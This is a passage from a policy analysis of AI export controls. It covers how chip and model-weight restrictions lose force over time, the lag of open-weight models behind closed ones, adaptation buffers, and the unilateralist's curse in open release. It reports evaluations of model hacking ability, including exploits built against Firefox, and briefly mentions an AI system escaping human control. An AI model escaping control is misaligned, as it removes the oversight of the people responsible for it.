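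A related argument is that American companies need foreign revenue to stay ahead. ITIF (2025), an American think tank, argued after the H20 ban that the American market alone was too small to fund the next generation of products, and cited NVIDIA's $5.5 billion loss from the ban. NVIDIA's accounts do little to support this so far. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, its data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier and about nine times what Huawei expected to earn from AI chips all year. Only about 2 per cent of that revenue came from the licensed sales to China. However, demand for AI chips was exceptionally strong, and lost Chinese sales would matter more in a slump.

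Huang is therefore probably right that restrictions give Huawei customers and practice it would otherwise have had to compete for, and Huawei will keep the skill it gains. But for restrictions to create a lasting competitor, Huawei must also get the machines needed to make better chips and improve faster than NVIDIA. Relaxing the restrictions later can't take back the benefit to Huawei, because by then the Chinese government has an industry to protect.

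### Did the Fable 5 order cost the United States trust?

The Commerce Department lifted its order on Fable 5 after 18 days, and customers abroad could use the model again almost at once. No foreign government obstructed their access, as one had with chip sales. If anything was lost permanently, it was these customers' confidence that they would not be cut off again.

Graylin and Rosenwasser think that confidence suffered badly, and they cite three foreign launches as evidence. Z.ai's launch came the day after the order. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Sakana, a leading Japanese laboratory, released Fugu Ultra and promoted it as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser write that all three announcements were responses to American policy.

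None of the three developers could have built a model from scratch in response to the order within a day or two, but they could have changed the release date and the advertising. Sakana's slogan mentions export controls, and Z.ai promised access without borders, so both companies evidently thought that customers were worried. The case for linking Rio's model to the order is weaker, because Graylin and Rosenwasser offer no sign of a connection except the date, and a city government could hardly have prepared a model over a weekend. The launches show that competitors saw an opportunity to sell, which is some evidence of distrust, but they don't show that any customer left.

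The usage figures in Graylin and Rosenwasser's article cover too long a period to isolate the order's effect. On OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. That rise began about a year and a half before the order. Low prices could explain much of it, and OpenRouter's users are the people who find it easiest to switch models. The article also reports that Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have built national models on Qwen. Such projects take months to prepare, so the governments had very likely chosen Qwen before June.

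A fairer test would compare foreign and American customers. The shutdown interrupted service for both, but only foreign customers had reason to fear that the next order would single them out. If Anthropic's foreign customers cut their use or let contracts lapse more often than its American customers after 1 July, and had not been doing so before 12 June, the order would be the likely cause. Government purchasing decisions would be even more useful evidence, because governments have the strongest reason to worry about depending on another state. But governments buy slowly, so the effect might take a year or more to appear.

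Distrust of American controls is also older than the Fable 5 order. In early 2025 CSIS predicted that some countries facing chip quotas under the AI Diffusion Rule might build a modest AI industry of their own, good enough to give them some independence from both Washington and Beijing. It also expected open models, which the rule didn't cover, to appeal to these countries. The government dropped the rule before anyone could see whether this would happen. But countries had already learned that the United States was willing to ration its technology to friendly states, so the Fable 5 order may have mostly confirmed an existing suspicion.

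Withdrawing the order can't undo what customers learned from it. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, it was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model, and the administration then extended restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Customers learned that Washington could cut off a model they were already using, with no notice, and that a developer might have to cut off everybody to comply.

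Even so, customers who have learned this don't have to stop using Fable 5. A bank in Frankfurt could keep using it because it is the best model for the work, while keeping an open-weight model installed on its own servers in case of another order. Graylin and Rosenwasser mention that Palantir, an American defence contractor, has publicly advised customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they can control their own fate. Such precautions would hardly show in Anthropic's sales figures, since the bank would still be paying for Fable 5. But if another order came, the bank could switch to the open-weight model the same afternoon, and the United States would have less to withhold.

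## How withholding loses its force over time

A bank in Frankfurt can keep a backup model on its own servers only because someone has published one good enough for its work. Better published models appear every few months, so losing access to a hosted American model matters a little less each time. Restrictions on chips also weaken, but more slowly. How quickly a restriction fails depends on its purpose. A government can rarely prevent others from gaining a particular capability for long, but it may be able to stay ahead of a rival for many years.

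### Leaks and substitutes

Besides buying AI chips through subsidiaries and renting them abroad, Chinese companies have obtained them from smugglers. In 2025, researchers at CNAS estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. That range is too wide to show whether smuggling is growing.

The price on China's unofficial market is a better guide to whether the restrictions are working. Eight H200s would cost about $216,000 at the price Chinese companies expected to pay NVIDIA, but a server containing eight sold unofficially for about $900,000. The server's other parts explain some of the difference, and Beijing's refusal to admit H200s explains more. Still, buyers probably wouldn't pay so much if smugglers could meet demand. If the unofficial price fell back towards the official one, the restrictions would probably have stopped working.

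A restriction on a model can fail more abruptly, because a thief needs to copy the weights only once.

A country that can't import a product can also learn to make it. Huawei expected to ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, twice as many as in 2025, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, a Taiwanese report relaying the *Wall Street Journal*. According to the report, NVIDIA's best chip has about four times the computing power of Huawei's best, so Huawei's 2026 output would have the computing power of at most 375,000 of NVIDIA's best chips.

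Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as NVIDIA in 2026. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly enough to keep it working. Even its 2026 output depends partly on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers supplied. With Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of NVIDIA's through 2028. Epoch AI expects the shortage to ease as Chinese memory production grows through 2030.

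Estimates of China's capacity to make the processors themselves vary more. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC could process 45,000 silicon wafers a month for advanced chips by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, enough that SMIC's capacity would no longer limit Huawei. The *Wall Street Journal*'s figure for Chinese chipmakers in 2025 is only about 30,000, and they plan to reach more than 500,000 by 2030. Wafer counts also overstate SMIC's capacity relative to that of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, SMIC gets far fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC and needs about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend processor, compared with about three months for comparable chips at TSMC.

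Huawei is nevertheless improving quickly. In September 2026 it brought forward the launch of its next flagship chip to the first quarter of 2027, and it says each generation will have roughly double the computing power of the last, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Huawei chips, though Chinese developers still rely on NVIDIA's for training. But NVIDIA's data-centre revenue more than doubled in the year to October 2026, while Huawei expected to double the number of AI chips it shipped. If the two companies' output of computing power grew at similar rates, China would have much more domestic computing power than a year earlier without narrowing the gap.

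### Why a fixed computing threshold erodes

More efficient training methods weaken a restriction even without smuggling or new factories. Rules often identify powerful models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The AI Diffusion Rule, for example, set its threshold for controlling model weights at 10²⁶ operations. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. If efficiency triples each year, a developer could match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today with a ninth as many in two years, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is far below the threshold.

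Researchers disagree about how fast efficiency improves. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites two studies of image recognition. One implies that efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year from 2012 to 2019, and the other, which runs to 2022, implies a factor of about 2.5. For language models, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given performance halves about every eight months (range five to fourteen), which means efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.8 a year (range 1.8 to 5.3). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in January 2025 that the rate had reached a factor of about four a year.

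| Yearly improvement | Operations needed after two years, if 10²⁶ today | Time until a tenth of the operations is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 4 times | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 years |
| 5.3 times | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 years |

Cheaper hardware adds to the effect. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, this would cut the cost of training a given model by a factor of eighteen in two years.

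These averages may overstate what small developers gain. Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that many of the measured improvements help mainly at large scale, and that small models have improved much more slowly. But a small group doesn't have to train its own model, because a large company can spend heavily to train a compact one and publish it. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that run on consumer graphics chips match the performance of the best AI within a year or less.

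A government could lower its threshold every year to keep covering the same ability, but it would then have to supervise more and more developers. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, imagines a nuclear bomb that needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could watch a few large facilities at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* points out that real nuclear controls took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those controls were partly enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Controls on AI chips can work the same way only while a dangerous ability still takes a great many chips.

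### Withholding an ability and keeping a lead

Falling costs help the leading developers too. Pilz and colleagues write a model's performance as *p* = *f*ₜ(*i*), where *i* is the money spent on computing power for training and *f*ₜ gives the performance it buys at time *t*. As methods and chips improve, *f*ₜ rises for every level of spending. The amount needed to reach a given performance falls, so more developers can afford it (the "access effect"), and a developer that spends the same amount as before gets a better model (the "performance effect").

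Suppose a leader spends ten times as much as a follower, neither changes its spending, and a dollar goes three times as far each year. After 2.1 years the follower can train the model that the leader trains today. But the leader's money also goes ten times as far by then, so the follower is still 2.1 years behind. In general, if the leader spends *R* times as much and a dollar goes *g* times as far each year, the lag in years is

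lag = log *R* / log *g*

A chip restriction that raised the ratio from 10 to 30 would lengthen the lag from 2.1 years to 3.1. The follower would still acquire each new ability, but a year later than it otherwise would, and the longer lag would last as long as the ratio did. Withholding may therefore keep a rival behind indefinitely, even though it only delays the rival's access to any given ability.

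The formula predicts a much longer lag than anyone has measured. Bernstein, an investment research firm cited in the Taiwanese report, estimates that China had 14 per cent as much AI computing power as the United States in 2025. At that ratio, the formula gives a lag of 1.8 years, but Chinese models have mostly trailed by less than a year. A country's total computing power is a poor measure of how much one developer uses for one model, and American companies use much of theirs to serve customers. Followers can also copy published methods and distil the leaders' models. Withholding chips may therefore protect a smaller lead than the difference in chips suggests.

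According to Pilz and colleagues, leaders can widen their lead by spending more, as OpenAI did between GPT-3, which cost about $4.6 million to train, and GPT-4, which reportedly cost up to $100 million. They lose that lead if performance reaches a ceiling. For example, programs could read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy by the early 2000s, so later improvements hardly mattered and everyone could catch up.

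Some dangerous abilities may have a ceiling. If a model can already guide a novice through making a known pathogen, a better model may add little to the danger. The access effect therefore matters most to a government worried about terrorists. The performance effect matters more to a government worried about a rival state, because what counts is the rival's strength relative to its own.

### How far published models lag behind

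The lag between the best open-weight models and the best models overall is the best available evidence of how long a company can keep an ability to itself by withholding the weights. Epoch AI measured this lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

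The estimated lag depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI's statistical test counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it outscores the older model in at least 5 per cent of resampled results. If the open-weight model's central estimate has to be higher, the lag grows to six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

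A security agency cares more about a model's hacking ability than its average score across many subjects. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. One network takes 32 steps to penetrate, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months before it, and on the networks it matched those released nearly seven months before it. AISI had found a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show how the models would fare against a well-protected company.

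Other measurements mostly agree. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes work by Lyptus Research that used 291 hacking tasks. Epoch AI published a hacking comparison in October 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a general index to find the first private model to score as high as GLM-5.2.

| Measured by | Ability | Lag of published models |
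|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General, GLM-5.2 only | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General, DeepSeek V4 Pro only | About 8 months |

The general figures are more likely to be too short than too long. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers aim more at the public ones, and *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The index also leaves out models that companies haven't released. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, notes that CAISI and Epoch AI both test models in simple set-ups rather than in the coding tools developers train them to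 use, so neither gives a complete picture.

A lag measured in months can also understate a large difference in ability. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best published model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest private American models. A later Chinese model, Kimi K3, outperformed GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the American leaders in a joint British and American test, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

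The measurements show both of Pilz and colleagues' effects. Each new ability became public within about a year, but published models were roughly as far behind in 2026 as in 2023. This doesn't show that government restrictions preserved the lead, because American companies keep their best weights private for commercial reasons too, and nobody knows how small the lag would have been if Chinese developers could have bought all the chips they wanted.

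### A half-life for denial

A half-life makes it easier to compare restrictions that weaken at different speeds. Let *T* be the time in which a restriction loses half its effect. The share of the effect left after *t* months is then

share left = 0.5^(*t*/*T*)

The effect of a restriction is the difference it makes. For a dangerous ability, the effect might be the number of hostile groups that still lack the ability because of the restriction. For chips, it might be how much less computing power a rival has because of the restriction.

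| Half-life | Share left after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 25% | 6% | 2% |
| 2 years | 71% | 50% | 35% |
| 5 years | 87% | 76% | 66% |

If a restriction's effect halves every *T* months, its total effect over all future months equals about 1.44 times *T* months at full strength. A restriction with a half-life of six months therefore does about as much in total as one that works perfectly for nearly nine months and then fails completely.

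Two measurements are enough to estimate *T*. Suppose chip controls leave a rival with 80 per cent less computing power than it would otherwise have had, and two years later with 60 per cent less. Three-quarters of the effect remains, which gives a half-life of 4.8 years. It is harder to establish how much computing power the rival would have had without the controls. China, for instance, has less than it could have because Beijing turned away H200 chips, and attributing that shortfall to American controls would make them look more durable than they are.

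For abilities withheld from the public, the lag between private and published models gives a rough estimate of *T*. If about half of what the leading companies keep private has a published equivalent after four to eight months, *T* is four to eight months for anyone with the hardware to run the published model. If the true lag is twice Epoch AI's stricter estimate of six months, *T* could be about a year. Repeating the same private tests on each new model would narrow the range, especially if the tests covered particular dangers. AISI's results cover only hacking, so they don't measure how quickly help with biological weapons spreads.

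For chips, *T* is probably several years, but the evidence is too limited to say whether it is closer to two or ten. Independent counts of Huawei's output and the memory it can obtain would help most, along with prices on the unofficial market. Arrests of smugglers are harder to interpret, since they could mean more smuggling or better policing. The relative lead shows no sign of decay, since the lag went from three months to four. However, the record is only about three years long, and the one-month difference may be too small to mean much.

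A smooth curve is also a simplification. The theft of one model's weights could end a restriction's effect overnight, and better enforcement can restore some of it, as BIS tried to do when it closed the loophole for Chinese subsidiaries. The formula also never falls below zero, whereas Huang thinks the restrictions will eventually leave China with a stronger chip industry than it would otherwise have had. If he is right, keeping a restriction too long would do harm, beyond the loss of its benefit.

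### What defenders can do with the delay

A restriction that fails after a year can still save lives if people use the year well. Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a dangerous ability first appearing in a private model and becoming widely available. In that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They can help hospitals and power companies improve their security, build defensive tools with the best private models, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. To defend against biological weapons, they can screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring, and prepare factories to make vaccines quickly.

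In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as more developers can build it, and that such control blocks useful applications as well as harmful ones. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given ability at a given level of diffusion, and present it as an addition to controls rather than a replacement.

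The value of a delay depends on how quickly defenders repair vulnerable systems. Suppose they repair 10 per cent of the remaining systems each month. They would repair 34 per cent in four months, 52 per cent in seven months and 72 per cent in a year. If they repair none, the delay only postpones the attacks. A government therefore has reason to withhold a model from the public while sharing it with defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

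The buffer for hacking was short in 2026. In April, AISI tested two private models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and recorded some of the largest jumps in ability it had ever seen. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities but trailed them at turning vulnerabilities into working attacks. Z.ai at first gave the model only to selected security partners, so it too left defenders some time.

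By late October Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to attack the Firefox web browser. Firefox's developers work in public, so anyone can read a security fix before users receive the update that contains it. The model used such fixes to produce working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 per release. Each attack needed only one click from the victim. Defenders have to get repairs to users sooner, because finding and repairing flaws faster would not solve this problem by itself. An adaptation buffer gives them time to do this kind of work.

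To lengthen the buffer, Toner suggests that companies delay publishing models with new abilities by months or years, and that researchers forecast dangerous abilities earlier so that defenders can start sooner. She opposes trying to prevent the spread of such abilities indefinitely, which she thinks would be ineffective and oppressive. She attributes that aim to Hendrycks and colleagues. But they too describe keeping AI from malicious users as temporary, so the practical disagreement may be smaller than she suggests. It is mainly about how much surveillance of chips and models a government should accept to gain another year.

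She also admits that adaptation may fail. A new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, or several dangers could arrive at once. She doesn't expect the strategy to help much against an AI system that escapes human control, because societies have long experience with people misusing dangerous tools but no experience with machines more capable than people.

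### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States kept its export limits on strong encryption after they had largely stopped working. Until 1996 it classed strong encryption as a munition. Companies could generally export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about a trillion possible keys. The limits were meant to let American intelligence agencies keep reading foreign messages.

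With encryption, all the routes by which AI restrictions weaken appeared within a decade. In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon reached other countries. The US government investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Foreign companies wrote their own encryption products, and by 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 from 35 countries.

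Cheaper computing also undermined the fixed limit, but in the opposite direction from a threshold on training. It made the permitted encryption easier to break. In 1997 a Berkeley graduate student used about 250 university computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. The next year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. American companies could therefore sell foreigners only products that criminals might break, while foreign competitors sold better ones. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export retail encryption with keys of any length to most countries after a single review.

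The export controls did keep strong encryption out of many ordinary products abroad for years, which probably made mass surveillance easier. But they worked worst against the people the government most wanted to watch, who had the strongest reason to seek out PGP or a foreign product. Some effects also remained after the controls were lifted. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still make many browsers and websites fall back on the weak keys designed to meet the old export rules.

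Restrictions on encryption resemble restrictions on publishing AI model weights more than restrictions on chips. A good programmer with an ordinary computer could write an encryption program from published descriptions, and foreign companies didn't need American hardware to compete. Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of chips that few companies can make, so a restriction on chips should last longer.

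Once nobody can break a cipher, a stronger one adds little, so the United States had no lead left to protect after foreign encryption products became good enough. AI models, however, are still improving at most of the work people want them to do, so a restriction that no longer keeps a rival from matching last year's model might still keep that rival from matching this year's.

The harm from lifting a restriction too early also depends on the technology. When strong encryption spread, intelligence agencies lost access to some messages, but banks, shops and their customers became safer. If a model could help a novice make a pathogen, its spread would bring no comparable protection. A restriction that some people evaded might then be worth keeping for as long as it delayed some attackers while vaccine makers used the time.

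## When several suppliers can release

The American limits on encryption applied only to American companies, while programmers elsewhere published encryption software freely. Restrictions on AI models have the same weakness. If developers in several countries have models with the same dangerous ability, any one of them can publish its weights. Nobody can recall published weights, so the other developers would then have little left to withhold. The argument for withholding AI at first assumes that one government can preserve the option to wait for better evidence, but any of these developers could remove that option.

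### How quickly the option disappears

Suppose five suppliers each have such a model, and each has a 10 per cent chance of publishing it in any given year, whatever the others do. Each then has a 90 per cent chance of holding back for a year, so the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent.

| Chance that nobody has published after | One supplier | Two suppliers | Five suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
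| 1 year | 90% | 81% | 59% |
| 2 years | 81% | 66% | 35% |
| 3 years | 73% | 53% | 21% |
| 5 years | 59% | 35% | 7% |

If each supplier has a 10 per cent chance of publishing each year, the chance that the ability is still private falls to 50 per cent in about six and a half years with one supplier, and in about 16 months with five. For the five together to be as safe as one, each would have to cut its yearly chance of publishing to about 2 per cent.

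A government that controls only one of the five suppliers can't do much to prevent a release. Stopping that supplier completely raises the chance of a first year without a release from 59 to 66 per cent.

It also matters which suppliers a government controls. Suppose that two of the five are keen to publish and each have a 50 per cent chance of doing so in the first year, while the other three are reluctant and each have a 2 per cent chance. The chance that nobody publishes that year is then 24 per cent. Stopping all three reluctant suppliers would raise it to only 25 per cent, but making the two keen suppliers as reluctant as the rest would raise it to 90 per cent.

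These figures assume that suppliers decide independently. If one government decided for all five, and had a 10 per cent chance each year of letting them publish, the chance of a year without a release would be 90 per cent, the same as for a single supplier. The chance of a release therefore depends more on the number of separate decisions than on the number of companies.

### Why well-meaning suppliers publish too much

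Even a careful supplier can publish something harmful. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that when several people can each take an action alone, one of them will take it more often than they should, even if they all want only the common good. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, but only one had to believe that a few rabbits would do little harm.

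In their model, an action has a true value *V*, which is negative if the action is harmful. Each of *N* agents estimates that value with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If *F*(*d*) is the probability that the error is below *d*, the probability that one agent wrongly takes a harmful action is

*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)

and the probability that at least one of them does is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

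Suppose the errors in developers' estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and publishing a model has a true value of −1. A single developer would wrongly publish 16 per cent of the time, but with five developers, at least one would do so 58 per cent of the time. The outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, which tends to be further above the true value when there are more developers.

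Having several suppliers does protect against too much caution. If the true value were +1, the chance that all five would wrongly hold back would be about one in ten thousand. A government that withholds a harmless model therefore does less damage to the world when other suppliers exist, although its own companies may lose customers to them.

Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse is milder when people can undo the action. A developer that misjudges a hosted model can shut it down but can't recall published weights, so the curse applies much more strongly to publishing weights.

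#### Ways to lift the curse

An agent can correct for the curse on its own, much as a careful bidder at an auction offers less than their estimate because the winner has usually overestimated. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an agent's estimate should be before it acts, assuming the action's true value is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. A developer that thinks publishing would do slightly more good than harm should therefore hold back if several others face the same choice.

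The agents could also share their evidence, hold a vote or obey a common law. American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and the pause held until they met the following February. But Bostrom and colleagues warn that if everyone obeys only national law, the problem moves from individuals to nations, because the most enthusiastic nation is the most likely to permit the action. If the five suppliers in the earlier example were under two governments, each with a 10 per cent chance a year of permitting release, the chance of no release in the first year would rise from 59 to 81 per cent.

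#### How well the model fits AI developers

The model assumes that everyone acts for the common good, but AI developers have other motives. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) attributes Chinese open releases partly to a desire for geopolitical prestige and a wish to undermine American companies' revenue. A developer with such motives might publish an AI model that it thought harmful on balance. Commercial motives can also discourage publication, since most leading American companies earn money by keeping their best weights private. The formula therefore can't predict how often AI developers will publish.

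It also assumes that the agents' errors are independent. AI developers read many of the same test results, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Shared mistakes make it less likely that one developer will publish while the rest correctly hold back, but more likely that all of them will misjudge a model, in which case a vote wouldn't help.

Another assumption is that the action has the same value whoever takes it. For AI models, the value depends on the order of release, because a second release of a similar model adds little danger. Once one developer has released a model, its competitors can fairly say that releasing similar ones would change little.

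The main objection to this approach is that, historically, many people who acted against their peers' wishes did good. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes this case against Bostrom and colleagues, who had conceded that their advice might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War. They reply that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that in the past people deferred too much to authority for other reasons, so the curse may have corrected an opposite bias. The objection is a good reason not to discourage dissent in general, but it is less persuasive about a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because one such release could do more harm than many useful ones did good.

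### American companies defend open release

Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and American officials considered acting against Chinese open models. The release prompted American companies to defend open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Jensen Huang led an open letter dated 24 July, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its 25 original signatories included Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and the security company CrowdStrike. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only leading developer that had declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

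The letter concedes that developers lose control of their weights when they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It still opposes a ban, arguing that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. It favours protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". This is a weak rule for an irreversible release, because by the time harm has been demonstrated, the developer can't withdraw the model.

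Signing the letter did not commit a company to publish anything. Google and OpenAI still depend on selling access to closed models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* says that American open releases are one-off events and that the leading laboratories don't open even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. It proposes giving laboratories legal protection to cooperate on security if they publish capable models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. This would add suppliers, but their number would matter less if every supplier's models had to pass a good test.

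Setting out Anthropic's position on 27 July, Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous abilities are "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about criminals, who probably don't operate as legitimate businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

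Amodei also rejects the letter's claim that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He worries that a model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences would take years to deploy. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain from rules that burdened its open competitors. But released weights can't be withdrawn, and Anthropic's position that the evidence must come before release follows more directly from this than the letter's position does.

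### Chinese suppliers become more selective

Chinese developers matter most here because they supply nearly all up-to-date open language models, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* In early July 2026, China's Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026).

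Xi Jinping then called for both openness and "security and controllability" in a speech on 17 July. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reads this as a tension Beijing had not resolved. He thinks the government can certainly stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so it must have considered the earlier releases an acceptable risk. Open models put Chinese technology into use around the world, and they help companies that have too few chips to serve many customers themselves. He thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests is more likely to change Beijing's mind than a fear of dissidents, whom it already watches closely.

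Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, saw a compromise emerging in August. Developers would publish basic models freely, submit the most advanced ones to a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones inside China.

#### The October draft

On 16 October China's Commerce Ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them in AI, to the country's export-control list. According to the journalists Ding and Anderson, the draft would ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. CNAS described the draft as a potential shift away from China's long-standing support for open weights.

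For leading general models it proposes licences instead of a ban. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a developer would need a licence to export the weights of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

- Training it took at least 10²⁶ operations. No released Chinese model was estimated to have reached this level by 20 October. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵.
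- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, which are the numbers that make up its weights. Four Chinese models did, including Kimi K3.
- It is among the world's top ten in public evaluations of its performance, usage, safety or some other quality.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* adds that the rule would cover models trained on "important data", which includes information that might endanger national security if leaked. Fewer models would need licences if they also had to meet this condition.

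The draft may restrict open release much less than these thresholds suggest. It exempts technology that is already public, and the government promises simpler procedures for open-source AI, such as automatic licences. Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is showing it can stop the outflow but is not stopping it. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final. A government that announces such a restriction in advance can therefore cause some of the irreversible releases it wants to restrict.

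The ministry did immediately require companies to register exports of the listed technologies, even though the rule is still a draft. The registration form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open release. Registration would give Beijing better information before it decided what to restrict.

#### What developers did in November

Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model in November without the weights. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ding and Anderson connect these decisions with the October draft, but some of the caution predates it. Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about vulnerabilities before it published the weights in August.

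Alibaba had also kept a flagship model closed before April, apparently for business reasons. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* cites ChinaTalk's earlier conclusion that Chinese companies won't be able to afford to train expensive models and then give them away. Money and government pressure both give developers a reason to withhold models, so November's decisions don't show how much control Beijing has over them.

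They were responding to a real danger. CrowdStrike reported in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. Reducing a model's hacking ability before publication leaves less for attackers to use, but fine-tuning may restore some of that ability.

### Can one country, or a few suppliers, hold back a dangerous ability?

Just Security argues that controls may gain time but can't determine who leads in AI once open releases have spread innovation around the world. Some people make the less careful argument that one country gains nothing by withholding AI while others publish it. They can point to Z.ai's release the day after the Fable 5 order.

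This argument holds for abilities that published models already have. But withholding an ability that no published model matches, such as Mythos 5's skill at hacking, still delays attackers until another supplier publishes a model that matches it.

The opposite conclusion is that restraint by a few leading suppliers is enough, because few companies can train such models. Even one supplier can make a large difference. In July 2026, the best closed American model was three points ahead of Moonshot's open model Kimi K3, which scored 57 on a widely used index of general ability, according to Rogin and Frankel in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*. The next-best open model, GLM-5.2, scored 51. If Moonshot alone had withheld its weights, the gap between closed and open models would have been nine points instead of three.

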